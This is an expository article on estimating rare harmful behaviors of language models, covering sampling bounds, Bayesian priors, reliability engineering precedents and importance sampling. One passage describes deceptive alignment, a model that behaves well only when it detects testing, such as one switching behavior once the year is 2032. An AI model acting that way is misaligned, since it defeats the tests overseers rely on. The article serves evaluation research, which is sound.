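# Estimating the probability of rare model behaviors beyond plain sampling

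## Defining the behavior, the inputs and the probability to be estimated

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine learning model does something too rare to show up in ordinary testing. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the behavior is usually harmful, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon or running a command that destroys a user's files. Developers look for such behavior before release by running the model on a set of test queries and counting the failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the usual size of a test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model receives billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a test of a thousand queries, but it would occur thousands of times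 a day after release.

Plain sampling, also called naive or direct Monte Carlo sampling, counts failures among ordinary runs of the unaltered model. With n runs, it gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/n, because the count is nearly always zero. Several newer methods try to measure these smaller probabilities. Most produce an estimate, which may be too high or too low. An upper bound, which is harder to obtain, is a value that the true probability exceeds with at most a stated chance, or never, under stated assumptions. The main open question of the subject is whether anyone can bound, rather than only estimate, the probability of a failure too rare to be expected within the test budget. The answer depends a good deal on which probability is meant.

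### How a language model produces an output

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the output is complete. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone who can see the token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely a given answer was. Adding up the probabilities of all the bad answers is much harder because there are so many possible outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model with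 a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of ten tokens.

A model's next token can be picked deterministically or at random. Deterministic decoding takes the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same output. Papers call this argmax decoding, greedy decoding, or sampling at temperature 0. Random decoding draws the token according to its probability, so the same query can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

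The model's layers lie between the input and the logits, and each layer computes a long vector of numbers called an activation. In the small models studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an activation has 512 entries, and a fixed matrix turns the last activation into the logits. Which token has the largest logit therefore depends only on the last activation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses this to restate a question about text as a question about a region in a space of vectors, where small continuous steps are possible. A person with the model's weights can also compute gradients, which measure how much a logit would change if the input or the weights changed slightly.

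Finally, the definition needs a judge, which is a simple program or another language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used the judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful queries. The judge grades each answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Many judges use a graded score and a cutoff. The cutoff is part of the definition of the behavior, so moving it changes the probability.

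### The formal problem

Wu and Hilton, who did their work at the Alignment Research Center, a research organization, gave the problem the form that later papers mostly start from. There is a model $M$ that maps inputs to outputs, an input distribution $D$ from which the inputs come, and a property $C$ that equals 1 if an output shows the target behavior and 0 if it does not. The wanted quantity is

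$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

the chance that an input $x$ drawn from $D$ leads the model to an output with the property.

$C$ has to give a yes or no for every possible output. $D$ has to be an explicit rule for drawing inputs, because the probability has no meaning without one. For example, "The model leaks passwords with probability $10^{-7}$" is incomplete without a description of how the requests are drawn.

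Wu and Hilton's experiments use the simplest version of the problem. The output is a single token under deterministic decoding, and the behavior is that this token equals a chosen target $t$, which happens when the logit of $t$ is higher than every other logit. They wrote eight input distributions, each of which draws every token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. These behaviors are not a practical concern, and the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that a developer could filter out a dangerous single token. The failures that matter probably involve long outputs or whole sequences of actions. The advantage of the simple setting is that the true probabilities can be measured fairly closely, because the models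 are small enough that Wu and Hilton could run each on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion.

### From a vague behavior to a formal one

The formal statement covers more than single tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that "writes buggy code", which is too vague as it stands. One can formalize it by giving the model's output to GPT-4 with the question "Does this code contain any bugs? Let's think step by step." and setting $C$ to 1 if the reply ends with YES. The same approach, with a named judge, a fixed question and a rule for reading the reply, would work for flattery, threats or bad medical advice. The judge should decode deterministically, since otherwise the same output could count as a failure in one run and not in another.

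With GPT-4 as the judge, the estimated probability is how often GPT-4 replies YES, which matches the frequency of bugs only as far as GPT-4 can find them. At probabilities like $10^{-6}$, if the judge is wrong one time in ten thousand, nearly all the outputs it flags could be false positives.

Jones and colleagues tried three definitions of a behavior that people do worry about, helping a user to make a dangerous chemical. The first is the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. The second is the probability of a single revealing keyword, given the query and the part of the sentence before it. This also takes a single pass and gives higher values, but it applies only to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. The third is the probability that the keyword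 appears anywhere in the answer, estimated by sampling whole answers. This comes closest to the real concern but takes the most computation. Jones and colleagues used the first two definitions for most of their experiments, so their results are mainly about those.

Whether the behavior has a graded score also affects which methods can be used later. Yang and colleagues give the example "The agent made a combination of tool calls that deleted important data". This is either true or false of a run, and there is no natural measure of how close a harmless run came to it. Methods that approach a failure in stages need such a measure, so someone has to define one.

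### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A deployed model's behavior depends on two random processes, the arrival of queries and the sampling of tokens. Papers in this field differ in which of the two they study, and Yang and colleagues classify earlier work accordingly.

With deterministic decoding, the only randomness is in the choice of input. Each input either triggers the behavior or does not, so the probability over inputs, which is the quantity Wu and Hilton estimate, is the share of the input distribution that triggers the behavior.

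The per-query probability is the fraction of answers that would show the behavior if the model answered the same query many times with random decoding. The query is fixed, so the only randomness comes from sampling the answer. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query-risk.

A developer about to release a model may care most about the chance of at least one failure over $n$ deployed queries. If every query fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that none fails is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

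$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Because real queries differ, Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk as $1 - \prod_{i}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the per-query probability for query $i$. If the queries are drawn independently from $D$, averaging over the possible draws gives the simpler formula again, with $p$ as the average per-query probability over $D$.

These numbers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose each request to a coding assistant is drawn uniformly at random from a list of ten million, and the target behavior is an answer with a command that erases the user's home folder. One oddly worded request produces that command under deterministic decoding, and half the time under random decoding. Another 100,000 requests, all about freeing up disk space, get a safe answer under deterministic decoding, but under random decoding each produces the command once in 10,000 answers.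 The remaining requests never produce it.

- The probability over inputs, with deterministic decoding, is one in ten million, or $10^{-7}$.
- The per-query probability is 0.5 for the odd request, $10^{-4}$ for a disk-space request and 0 for anything else. Its average over the list is $(0.5 + 100{,}000 \times 10^{-4})/10^{7}$, or about $1.05 \times 10^{-6}$.
- The chance of at least one erased folder over a million requests is about 65% with random decoding. With deterministic decoding it is about 9.5%.

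The model's weights are the same throughout. A tester who measured only deterministic outputs would understate by a factor of ten the failure rate of a product that samples its answers. One who tested only the unusual request would report that the assistant erases folders half the time.

When $np$ is close to 1, it is easy to confuse the expected number of failures in $n$ queries with the probability of at least one. With a million queries a day and a probability of $10^{-6}$, the expected number is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some days have two or three failures and others have none. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues confuse the two and give the chance as approximately 1. The approximation $1-(1-p)^n \approx np$ is accurate only when $np$ is small.

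The gap between deterministic and random decoding also appears in real models. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safety training). Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. When they drew 10,000 answers per query at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may be due to the judge's mistakes, since one false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough for a query to be counted. Still, a model that looks safe when asked each query once can have small, nonzero failure probabilities on many queries.

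Jones and colleagues also use two summaries of how per-query probabilities vary across queries. The worst-query risk is the highest per-query probability among $n$ queries, roughly the strength of the best jailbreak that anyone will find by chance. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose per-query probability exceeds a threshold. Under deterministic decoding, every per-query probability is 0 or 1, so the behavior frequency equals Wu and Hilton's probability over inputs.

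### Why estimate a failure that no test has shown

One reason is the volume of use. OpenAI (2025) reported in July of that year that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a behavior with an average probability of $10^{-6}$ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same calculation. Traffic is probably heavier now, since OpenAI reported over half a billion users in 2025 and more than 1 billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

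For an embarrassing behavior, 2,500 cases a day may be tolerable, but Wu and Hilton are concerned with behavior so catastrophic that even one occurrence in deployment is unacceptable. The average probability per message would have to stay under about $10^{-14}$ to keep the chance of a single failure below 1% during a year of 2.5 billion messages a day. The rarest events for which experiments in this field have reference values have probabilities of around $10^{-9}$.

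The other reason is that inputs change after release. Suppose a popular article sends many people to the imaginary coding assistant with disk-space questions, and the share of requests that are about disk space rises from 1% to 50%. The average failure probability rises almost fiftyfold, although the model hasn't changed. If a malicious user discovers the odd wording and passes it on, the failure rate among those who use it is one in two. Jones and colleagues separate this problem from the problem of volume by assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption is reasonable for studying scale but will often be false in practice.

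An extreme case of changing inputs is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for signs of whether it is under test and behaves well only when it is. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of present-day queries would reveal the change in behavior. Wu and Hilton propose writing an input distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input that could occur in deployment, and estimating the probability of catastrophe over that distribution. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined very strictly, because a loose definition would pick up accidents on such a wide range of inputs. The test would also need an estimator that works at extremely small probabilities, and nobody has yet run such a test on a large model.

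### Where the methods come from

Engineers and physicists were estimating rare events long before language models existed. Yang and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which a simulation produces a single number, such as an option price or the length of a queue, and the rare event occurs when that number passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues took their method from a technique that Huber and Kim published in 1996 for physical simulations. Parulekar and Liu adapted adaptive multilevel splitting, which they trace to work by Guyader and others in 2011 and which Webb and colleagues had applied to image classifiers in 2019. Work on language models began in the autumn of 2024. That September, the Alignment Research Center argued in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* for methods that do not depend on running the model on concrete inputs, and Wu and Hilton's experiments followed in October.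 Jones and colleagues published in February 2025, and the papers by Angell, Parulekar, Yang, Liu and their coauthors all date from 2026. The older techniques are harder to use on text, because making a failure more likely takes coordinated changes across a long sequence of tokens, each of which depends on all those before it.

### The methods, the access they need and what they estimate

Four families of methods go beyond plain sampling. Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution in which the behavior is more common, then reweights the draws to recover the original probability. Splitting keeps a population of partial or modified samples, copying those that look closer to the behavior and dropping others. Parulekar and Liu use a multilevel version, which expresses the small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities and estimates each from the population at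 that stage. Liu and colleagues use a version that gives every partial output a weight, then estimates the probability by summing the weights of the finished outputs that show the behavior. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to activations or logits and estimates the rare event's probability from its tail. Forecasting measures per-query probabilities on a small set of queries and extrapolates the pattern to a much larger set.

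Access to the model often determines the choice of estimation method before accuracy is considered. A customer of a commercial model may see only its outputs, perhaps with some token probabilities. Computing gradients and reading activations normally require the weights, which only the developer has for the leading closed models. The probability to be estimated matters as much as access, because a good estimate of how often a behavior occurs across inputs under deterministic decoding does not give its probability on a single query with random decoding.

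| Method | Access needed | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs only | Any of the three, if common enough to appear |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Logits and gradients; the probability of each input under $D$ | Probability over inputs |
| Importance sampling over outputs (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Token probabilities, plus the ability to alter activations (Angell) or to change weights using gradients (Yang) | Per-query probability |
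| Splitting of partial outputs (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial outputs; activations or a score to guide the search | Per-query probability |
| Splitting among activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Last-layer activations and the matrix that yields the logits | Probability over inputs |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Logits, or last-layer activations and the matrix that yields the logits | Probability over inputs |
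| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many outputs per query | Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and the chance of at least one failure over $n$ queries |

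## Working out what plain sampling can establish

Plain sampling produces two numbers, the number of runs n and the number of failures k. For a rare behavior, k is usually zero. A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability, without any assumptions about the model's internals, but that bound is never much lower than 1/n.

### A test with no failures

Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ runs pass is $(1-p)^n$, which is tiny if $p$ is large. The tester can therefore rule out every value of $p$ that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value solves

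$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small clinical trials, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

Wu and Hilton gave each of their methods a budget of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs of the model. If the behavior appears in none of that many runs, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. A bound of $10^{-6}$ takes three million runs without the behavior. For a behavior so catastrophic that its probability must stay under $10^{-14}$ per message, the tester would need $3 \times 10^{14}$ such runs, or about 330 years of traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day.

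The 95% describes the procedure. If the true probability were above the bound, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true probability is below the bound. Calculating that chance requires saying how plausible the different values were before the test.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the true value. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect appears only after a medicine is on the market, drug regulators' guidance is to assign its frequency from the $3/n$ limit of the earlier trials, which can make the side effect look more common than it is.

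The meaning of the bound depends on how the tester drew the runs. If each run uses a new query from the input distribution and one randomly decoded answer, $p$ is the average per-query probability of failure over that distribution. Suppose the tester instead spends the 65,536 runs on 64 queries, with 1,024 answers to each, and again sees no failure. Up to 4.6% of the queries in the distribution could still fail every time, because 64 random queries would have a 5% chance of including none of them. This makes the bound on the average a thousand times weaker for the same number of runs. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

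### A test with a few failures

With $k$ failures the natural estimate of $p$ is $k/n$. The usual exact interval around it, the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the argument about clean tests to both sides. Its upper end $p_U$ is the probability at which a tester would see $k$ or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end $p_L$ is the probability at which a tester would see $k$ or more only 2.5% of the time:

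$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

Intervals built this way contain the true probability in at least 95% of tests, whatever that probability is. When $k=0$, the lower end is zero. The intervals for 65,536 runs are as follows.

| Failures seen | Estimate $k/n$ | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
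| 1 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to $8.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10 | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 100 | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The upper end for zero failures is a little higher than the earlier $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. A tester who wants only an upper bound can allow the full 5% on that side.

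With a single failure, the upper end of the interval is about 220 times the lower end. Ten failures still leave an uncertainty of roughly a factor of two either way. For ten harmful answers in 10,000, a per-query estimate of $10^{-3}$, Angell and colleagues give an interval from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The upper end must be a misprint, because it is below the lower end, and should be about $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$.

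A common shortcut computes the interval as $k/n$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assuming that averages of many runs follow a bell curve. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero. With one failure in 65,536 runs, the interval starts below zero and ends at $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, about half the exact upper end. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks, though adequate on benchmarks with thousands of examples. That threshold makes sense for ordinary success rates, but for rare failures the shortcut's accuracy depends on the number of failures observed, and it can be badly wrong even with tens of thousands of runs.

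### The cost of a precise estimate

If each run counts as 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, where the expected number is $np$. At $p = 10^{-6}$, this means $10^8$ runs, each of which the judge also has to read. A rougher estimate, with a relative standard error of 50%, requires four expected failures and therefore four million runs. For the same relative error, each tenfold decrease in $p$ requires ten times as many runs.

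Wu and Hilton tested their methods on target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and write that plain sampling on their budget of 65,536 runs would almost never give a positive estimate in that range. The formulas above show that this is true for most of the range but not for the top of it. At $10^{-5}$, 65,536 runs have a 48% chance of producing the token at least once. At $10^{-6}$ the chance is about 6%, and at $10^{-9}$ about one in 15,000.

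The reference probabilities come from $2^{32}$ runs. A token with probability $10^{-5}$ should appear in about 43,000 of them, which gives a relative standard error of half a percent. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ should appear in only about four, which gives a relative standard error of nearly 50%. For tokens this rare, part of any disagreement between an estimator and the reference will be noise in the reference.

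Wu and Hilton give $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$ as an example of two probabilities that plain sampling can't tell apart. With 65,536 runs, the chance of never seeing the behavior is 99.9993% in the first case and practically 100% in the second.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues sampled five models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests, or 3.13 million answers per model.

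| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy results for the last four models come from five, five, three and one harmful answers. If the 313 requests are a random sample of similar requests, the exact interval is 0.5% to 3.7% for five harmful answers and 0.01% to 1.8% for one. These intervals overlap so much that the greedy test gives almost no evidence about which of the four models is safest. Angell and colleagues report that the order of two models changed with more sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which tied with Qwen2.5-7B in the greedy test, gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more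 requests after that. They call the Llama model Llama-3.2-8B, which is not one of the five models, so they evidently mean Llama-3.1-8B.

The percentages in the right-hand column depend on the number of tries per request as well as on the models. A request with a per-query probability of $10^{-4}$ has a 63% chance of producing a harmful answer within 10,000 tries, while one at $10^{-5}$ has a 9.5% chance. With 100,000 tries per request, the column's percentages would probably be higher still. They are useful for comparing models given the same number of tries, but they don't measure how often a user would get a harmful answer.

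For a request with no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, the rule of three puts the per-query probability below $3 \times 10^{-4}$. For the bounds on all 313 requests to hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$. Angell and colleagues note that other safety evaluations draw hundreds of answers per prompt. Three hundred harmless answers only show that the per-query probability is below about 1%.

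If a model never gave a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flagged two in every 100,000 answers, about 18% of the requests would still end up in the right-hand column, which would account for the whole Olmo result. Explaining the Llama-3.1-8B result this way would require a false-alarm rate about seven times higher. The judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's, but the large gap between the models is still better evidence of a real effect than the Olmo figure alone.

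### The argument about ultra-reliable software

Engineers ran into the $3/n$ limit decades ago with computers that fly aircraft and shut down reactors. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The requirement left out software faults, and they concluded that nobody could show that software met the same standard. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

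Butler and Finelli start with the same model of independent runs that gives the rule of three. A system that fails with probability $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, over a million years, between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system, and that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

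They allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. A system that handles one input a month, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same level. A popular language model is nearly the opposite case. Its developer can run thousands of copies in parallel, which makes millions of tests feasible, but users' queries run in parallel too. Testing as many queries as users send in a day takes roughly a day's worth of the computing power that serves them.

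Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an observer begins with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. They first try a prior meant to express complete ignorance. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

so the odds are even that the system will survive another $t_0$ hours. By this formula, an observer who wants even odds of surviving a billion hours has to watch a billion hours without a failure.

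They admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. So they ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running a million hours without failing. Under one such prior, the observer already puts that chance at 45.8% before the test begins, so the test adds only about 4 percentage points.

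A strong prior can be legitimate if good evidence supports it, and the obvious source of evidence is the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that this record adds less than one might hope. If all $n$ earlier products from the same process met the requirement, and the observer starts with no other information, the chance that the next one will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes out of five, there is still a one-in-seven chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they point out that software engineers have no convincing way to measure this resemblance. A developer who argued from the good record of earlier language models would face the same difficulty, especially if the new model was larger or had new tools.

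Fixing a fault can introduce another, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long further period without failures can give confidence in the fix. Similarly, a developer who retrains a model after finding a failure is now testing a different model, and can't simply add the clean runs from before retraining to those from after.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends probabilistic testing but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Another response to this limit is to design the surrounding system to tolerate less reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software.

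### How much the prior contributes

The prior's effect on the result of a language model test is easy to calculate with the Beta distribution, a family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. If the prior for $p$ is $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ and the test has $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$. Each clean run adds one to the second parameter, so a prior with a very large $b$ has the same effect as many clean runs that nobody has performed.

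Suppose three testers see the same 65,536 clean runs, and each wants to know whether $p$ is below $10^{-6}$. The first starts with a $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ prior, which treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The second starts with $\text{Beta}(0.1, 1)$, which strongly favors very small values. The third is confident in the model and starts with $\text{Beta}(1,\; 2.93 \text{ million})$.

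| Prior | Belief that $p < 10^{-6}$ before the test | The same belief after it | 95% upper limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ | 0.0001% | 6% | $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $\text{Beta}(0.1,1)$ | 25% | 80% | $8.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $\text{Beta}(1,\; 2.93\text{ million})$ | 94.7% | 95.0% | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The first tester's upper limit matches the one from the rule of three. The confident tester can report 95% certainty that the behavior occurs less than once in a million runs, but the test raised that certainty by only 0.3 percentage points. The confident tester's prior is equivalent to about 2.93 million clean runs, while the model produced 65,536, or 2% of the total.

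The $\text{Beta}(0.1,1)$ tester seems to have learned much more, since the belief that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ has risen from 25% to 80%. The test did this by making values well above $1/n$ implausible, and it barely changed how the remaining belief is spread over the smaller values. Both before and after the test, this tester thought that if $p$ was below $10^{-6}$, there was a 40% chance that it was also below $10^{-10}$.

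A tester who reports a Bayesian limit far below $3/n$ should therefore also report the prior and the reasons for it. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the limit is low because of the testing or because the tester already trusted the model.

### What a better method has to add

A test with no failures is about equally likely for every failure probability far below $1/n$, so no analysis of the passes and failures alone can distinguish between those probabilities. Doing so requires additional information or assumptions.

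One source of information is the model's internals. Plain sampling treats a run in which the target token ranked second the same as one in which it ranked ten-thousandth. The logits show the difference, and activations and gradients can show what raised or lowered the token's rank.

A search procedure also helps, because the tester can find a failure without waiting for one to appear in random samples. If the tester finds a harmful answer and multiplies its token probabilities to get $10^{-12}$, the per-query probability of failure is at least $10^{-12}$. Plain sampling would need trillions of runs to show that. However, this is only a lower bound, and an upper bound would require some assurance that the search had not missed other, more likely failures.

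The remaining option is to assume something about the tail, for example that the highest per-query probabilities follow a smooth curve that a tester can fit on a small sample and extend. Assumptions can lower an estimate by many orders of magnitude, and Butler and Finelli describe an earlier case in which an assumption failed. Engineers hoped to make systems very reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, at least two fail together only about three times in $10^{12}$ runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

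That experiment could detect the problem only because joint failures were fairly common. Butler and Finelli imagine a more reliable system, in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

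## Searching for failing inputs and reweighting them

A tester can search for failing inputs instead of waiting for rare failures to turn up. The share of failures found this way overestimates the failure rate, because the search makes failures far more common than they are in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a known distribution that favors failures, then weights each failure by the probability of its input in ordinary use divided by its probability under that distribution.

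### The identity behind importance sampling

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the input distribution, and let $C(x)$ be 1 if the model's output on $x$ shows the target behavior and 0 if it does not. The wanted probability $P$ is the sum of $p(x)$ over all failing inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$, the probability of $x$ under some other distribution, leaves the sum unchanged:

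$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,C(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x)\right].$$

Here $q$ is the proposal distribution and $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ is the importance weight. The tester draws $n$ inputs from $q$, runs the model on each, adds up the weights of the failing inputs, and divides by $n$. If $q$ makes a failing input a thousand times as likely as $p$ does, each appearance of that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

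The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly $P$, as long as $q$ gives nonzero probability to every failing input that $p$ can produce. A single run can still be far off. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

### What makes a good proposal

Suppose a draw from $q$ fails with probability $h$, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of the weights among failing draws divided by their mean. The relative standard error of the estimate is then

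$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1+c^2}{h}-1\right)}.$$

A good proposal makes failures common, so that $h$ is large, and gives them all similar weights, so that $c$ is small. In plain sampling, $q = p$, so every weight is 1, $h$ equals $P$, and the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1-P)/(nP)}$.

The ideal proposal is the input distribution restricted to failing inputs, $q^*(x) = p(x)\,C(x)/P$. Every draw from it fails and has weight $P$, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, call it the zero-variance distribution. Its formula contains $P$, so nobody can use it directly, and practical methods try to approximate it.

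Two measures of the gap between $q^*$ and $q$ determine how many draws the tester needs. The relative variance of the estimate equals the chi-squared divergence between them, divided by $n$. This divergence is the average of $q^*(x)/q(x)$ over inputs drawn from $q^*$, minus one, and *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes it as arising naturally from the theory. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the variance can greatly overstate the number of draws needed. They put the number at roughly

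$$n \approx \exp\big(D(q^*\,\|\,q)\big),$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln\big(q^*(x)/q(x)\big)$ over inputs drawn from $q^*$. Their result requires this logarithm to vary little from one failure to the next.

Both averages weight each kind of failure by how often it occurs in ordinary use, so a proposal that often finds one kind can still score badly on both.

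### A worked example

Suppose an input consists of ten independent tokens, each of which is A with probability 0.1. The model fails exactly when all ten tokens are A, so the failure probability is $P = 0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$. Plain sampling would produce one failure in ten billion runs on average.

The tester chooses a proposal in which each token is A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.02 and something else with probability 0.08. A draw is now all A with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and its weight is $(0.1/0.9)^{10} = 2.87 \times 10^{-10}$. In 1,000 draws about 349 will fail, giving an estimate of

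$$\frac{349 \times 2.87 \times 10^{-10}}{1{,}000} \approx 1.00 \times 10^{-10}.$$

All failing draws have the same weight, so $c = 0$ and the relative standard error is about 4%. Plain sampling would need about five trillion runs to reach the same error.

### When the proposal misses a group of failures

Now suppose the model also fails when all ten tokens are B. This happens with probability $0.2^{10} = 1.02 \times 10^{-7}$, about a thousand times as often as all A, so the true value of $P$ rises to $1.025 \times 10^{-7}$. The tester doesn't know about this second failure and keeps the same proposal.

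Under that proposal, a draw is all B with probability $0.02^{10}$, or about $10^{-17}$, so a thousand draws will almost certainly contain none. The tester again sees about 349 failures, all with the same weight, and reports a probability of $10^{-10}$ with an estimated error of 4%, although the true probability is a thousand times higher.

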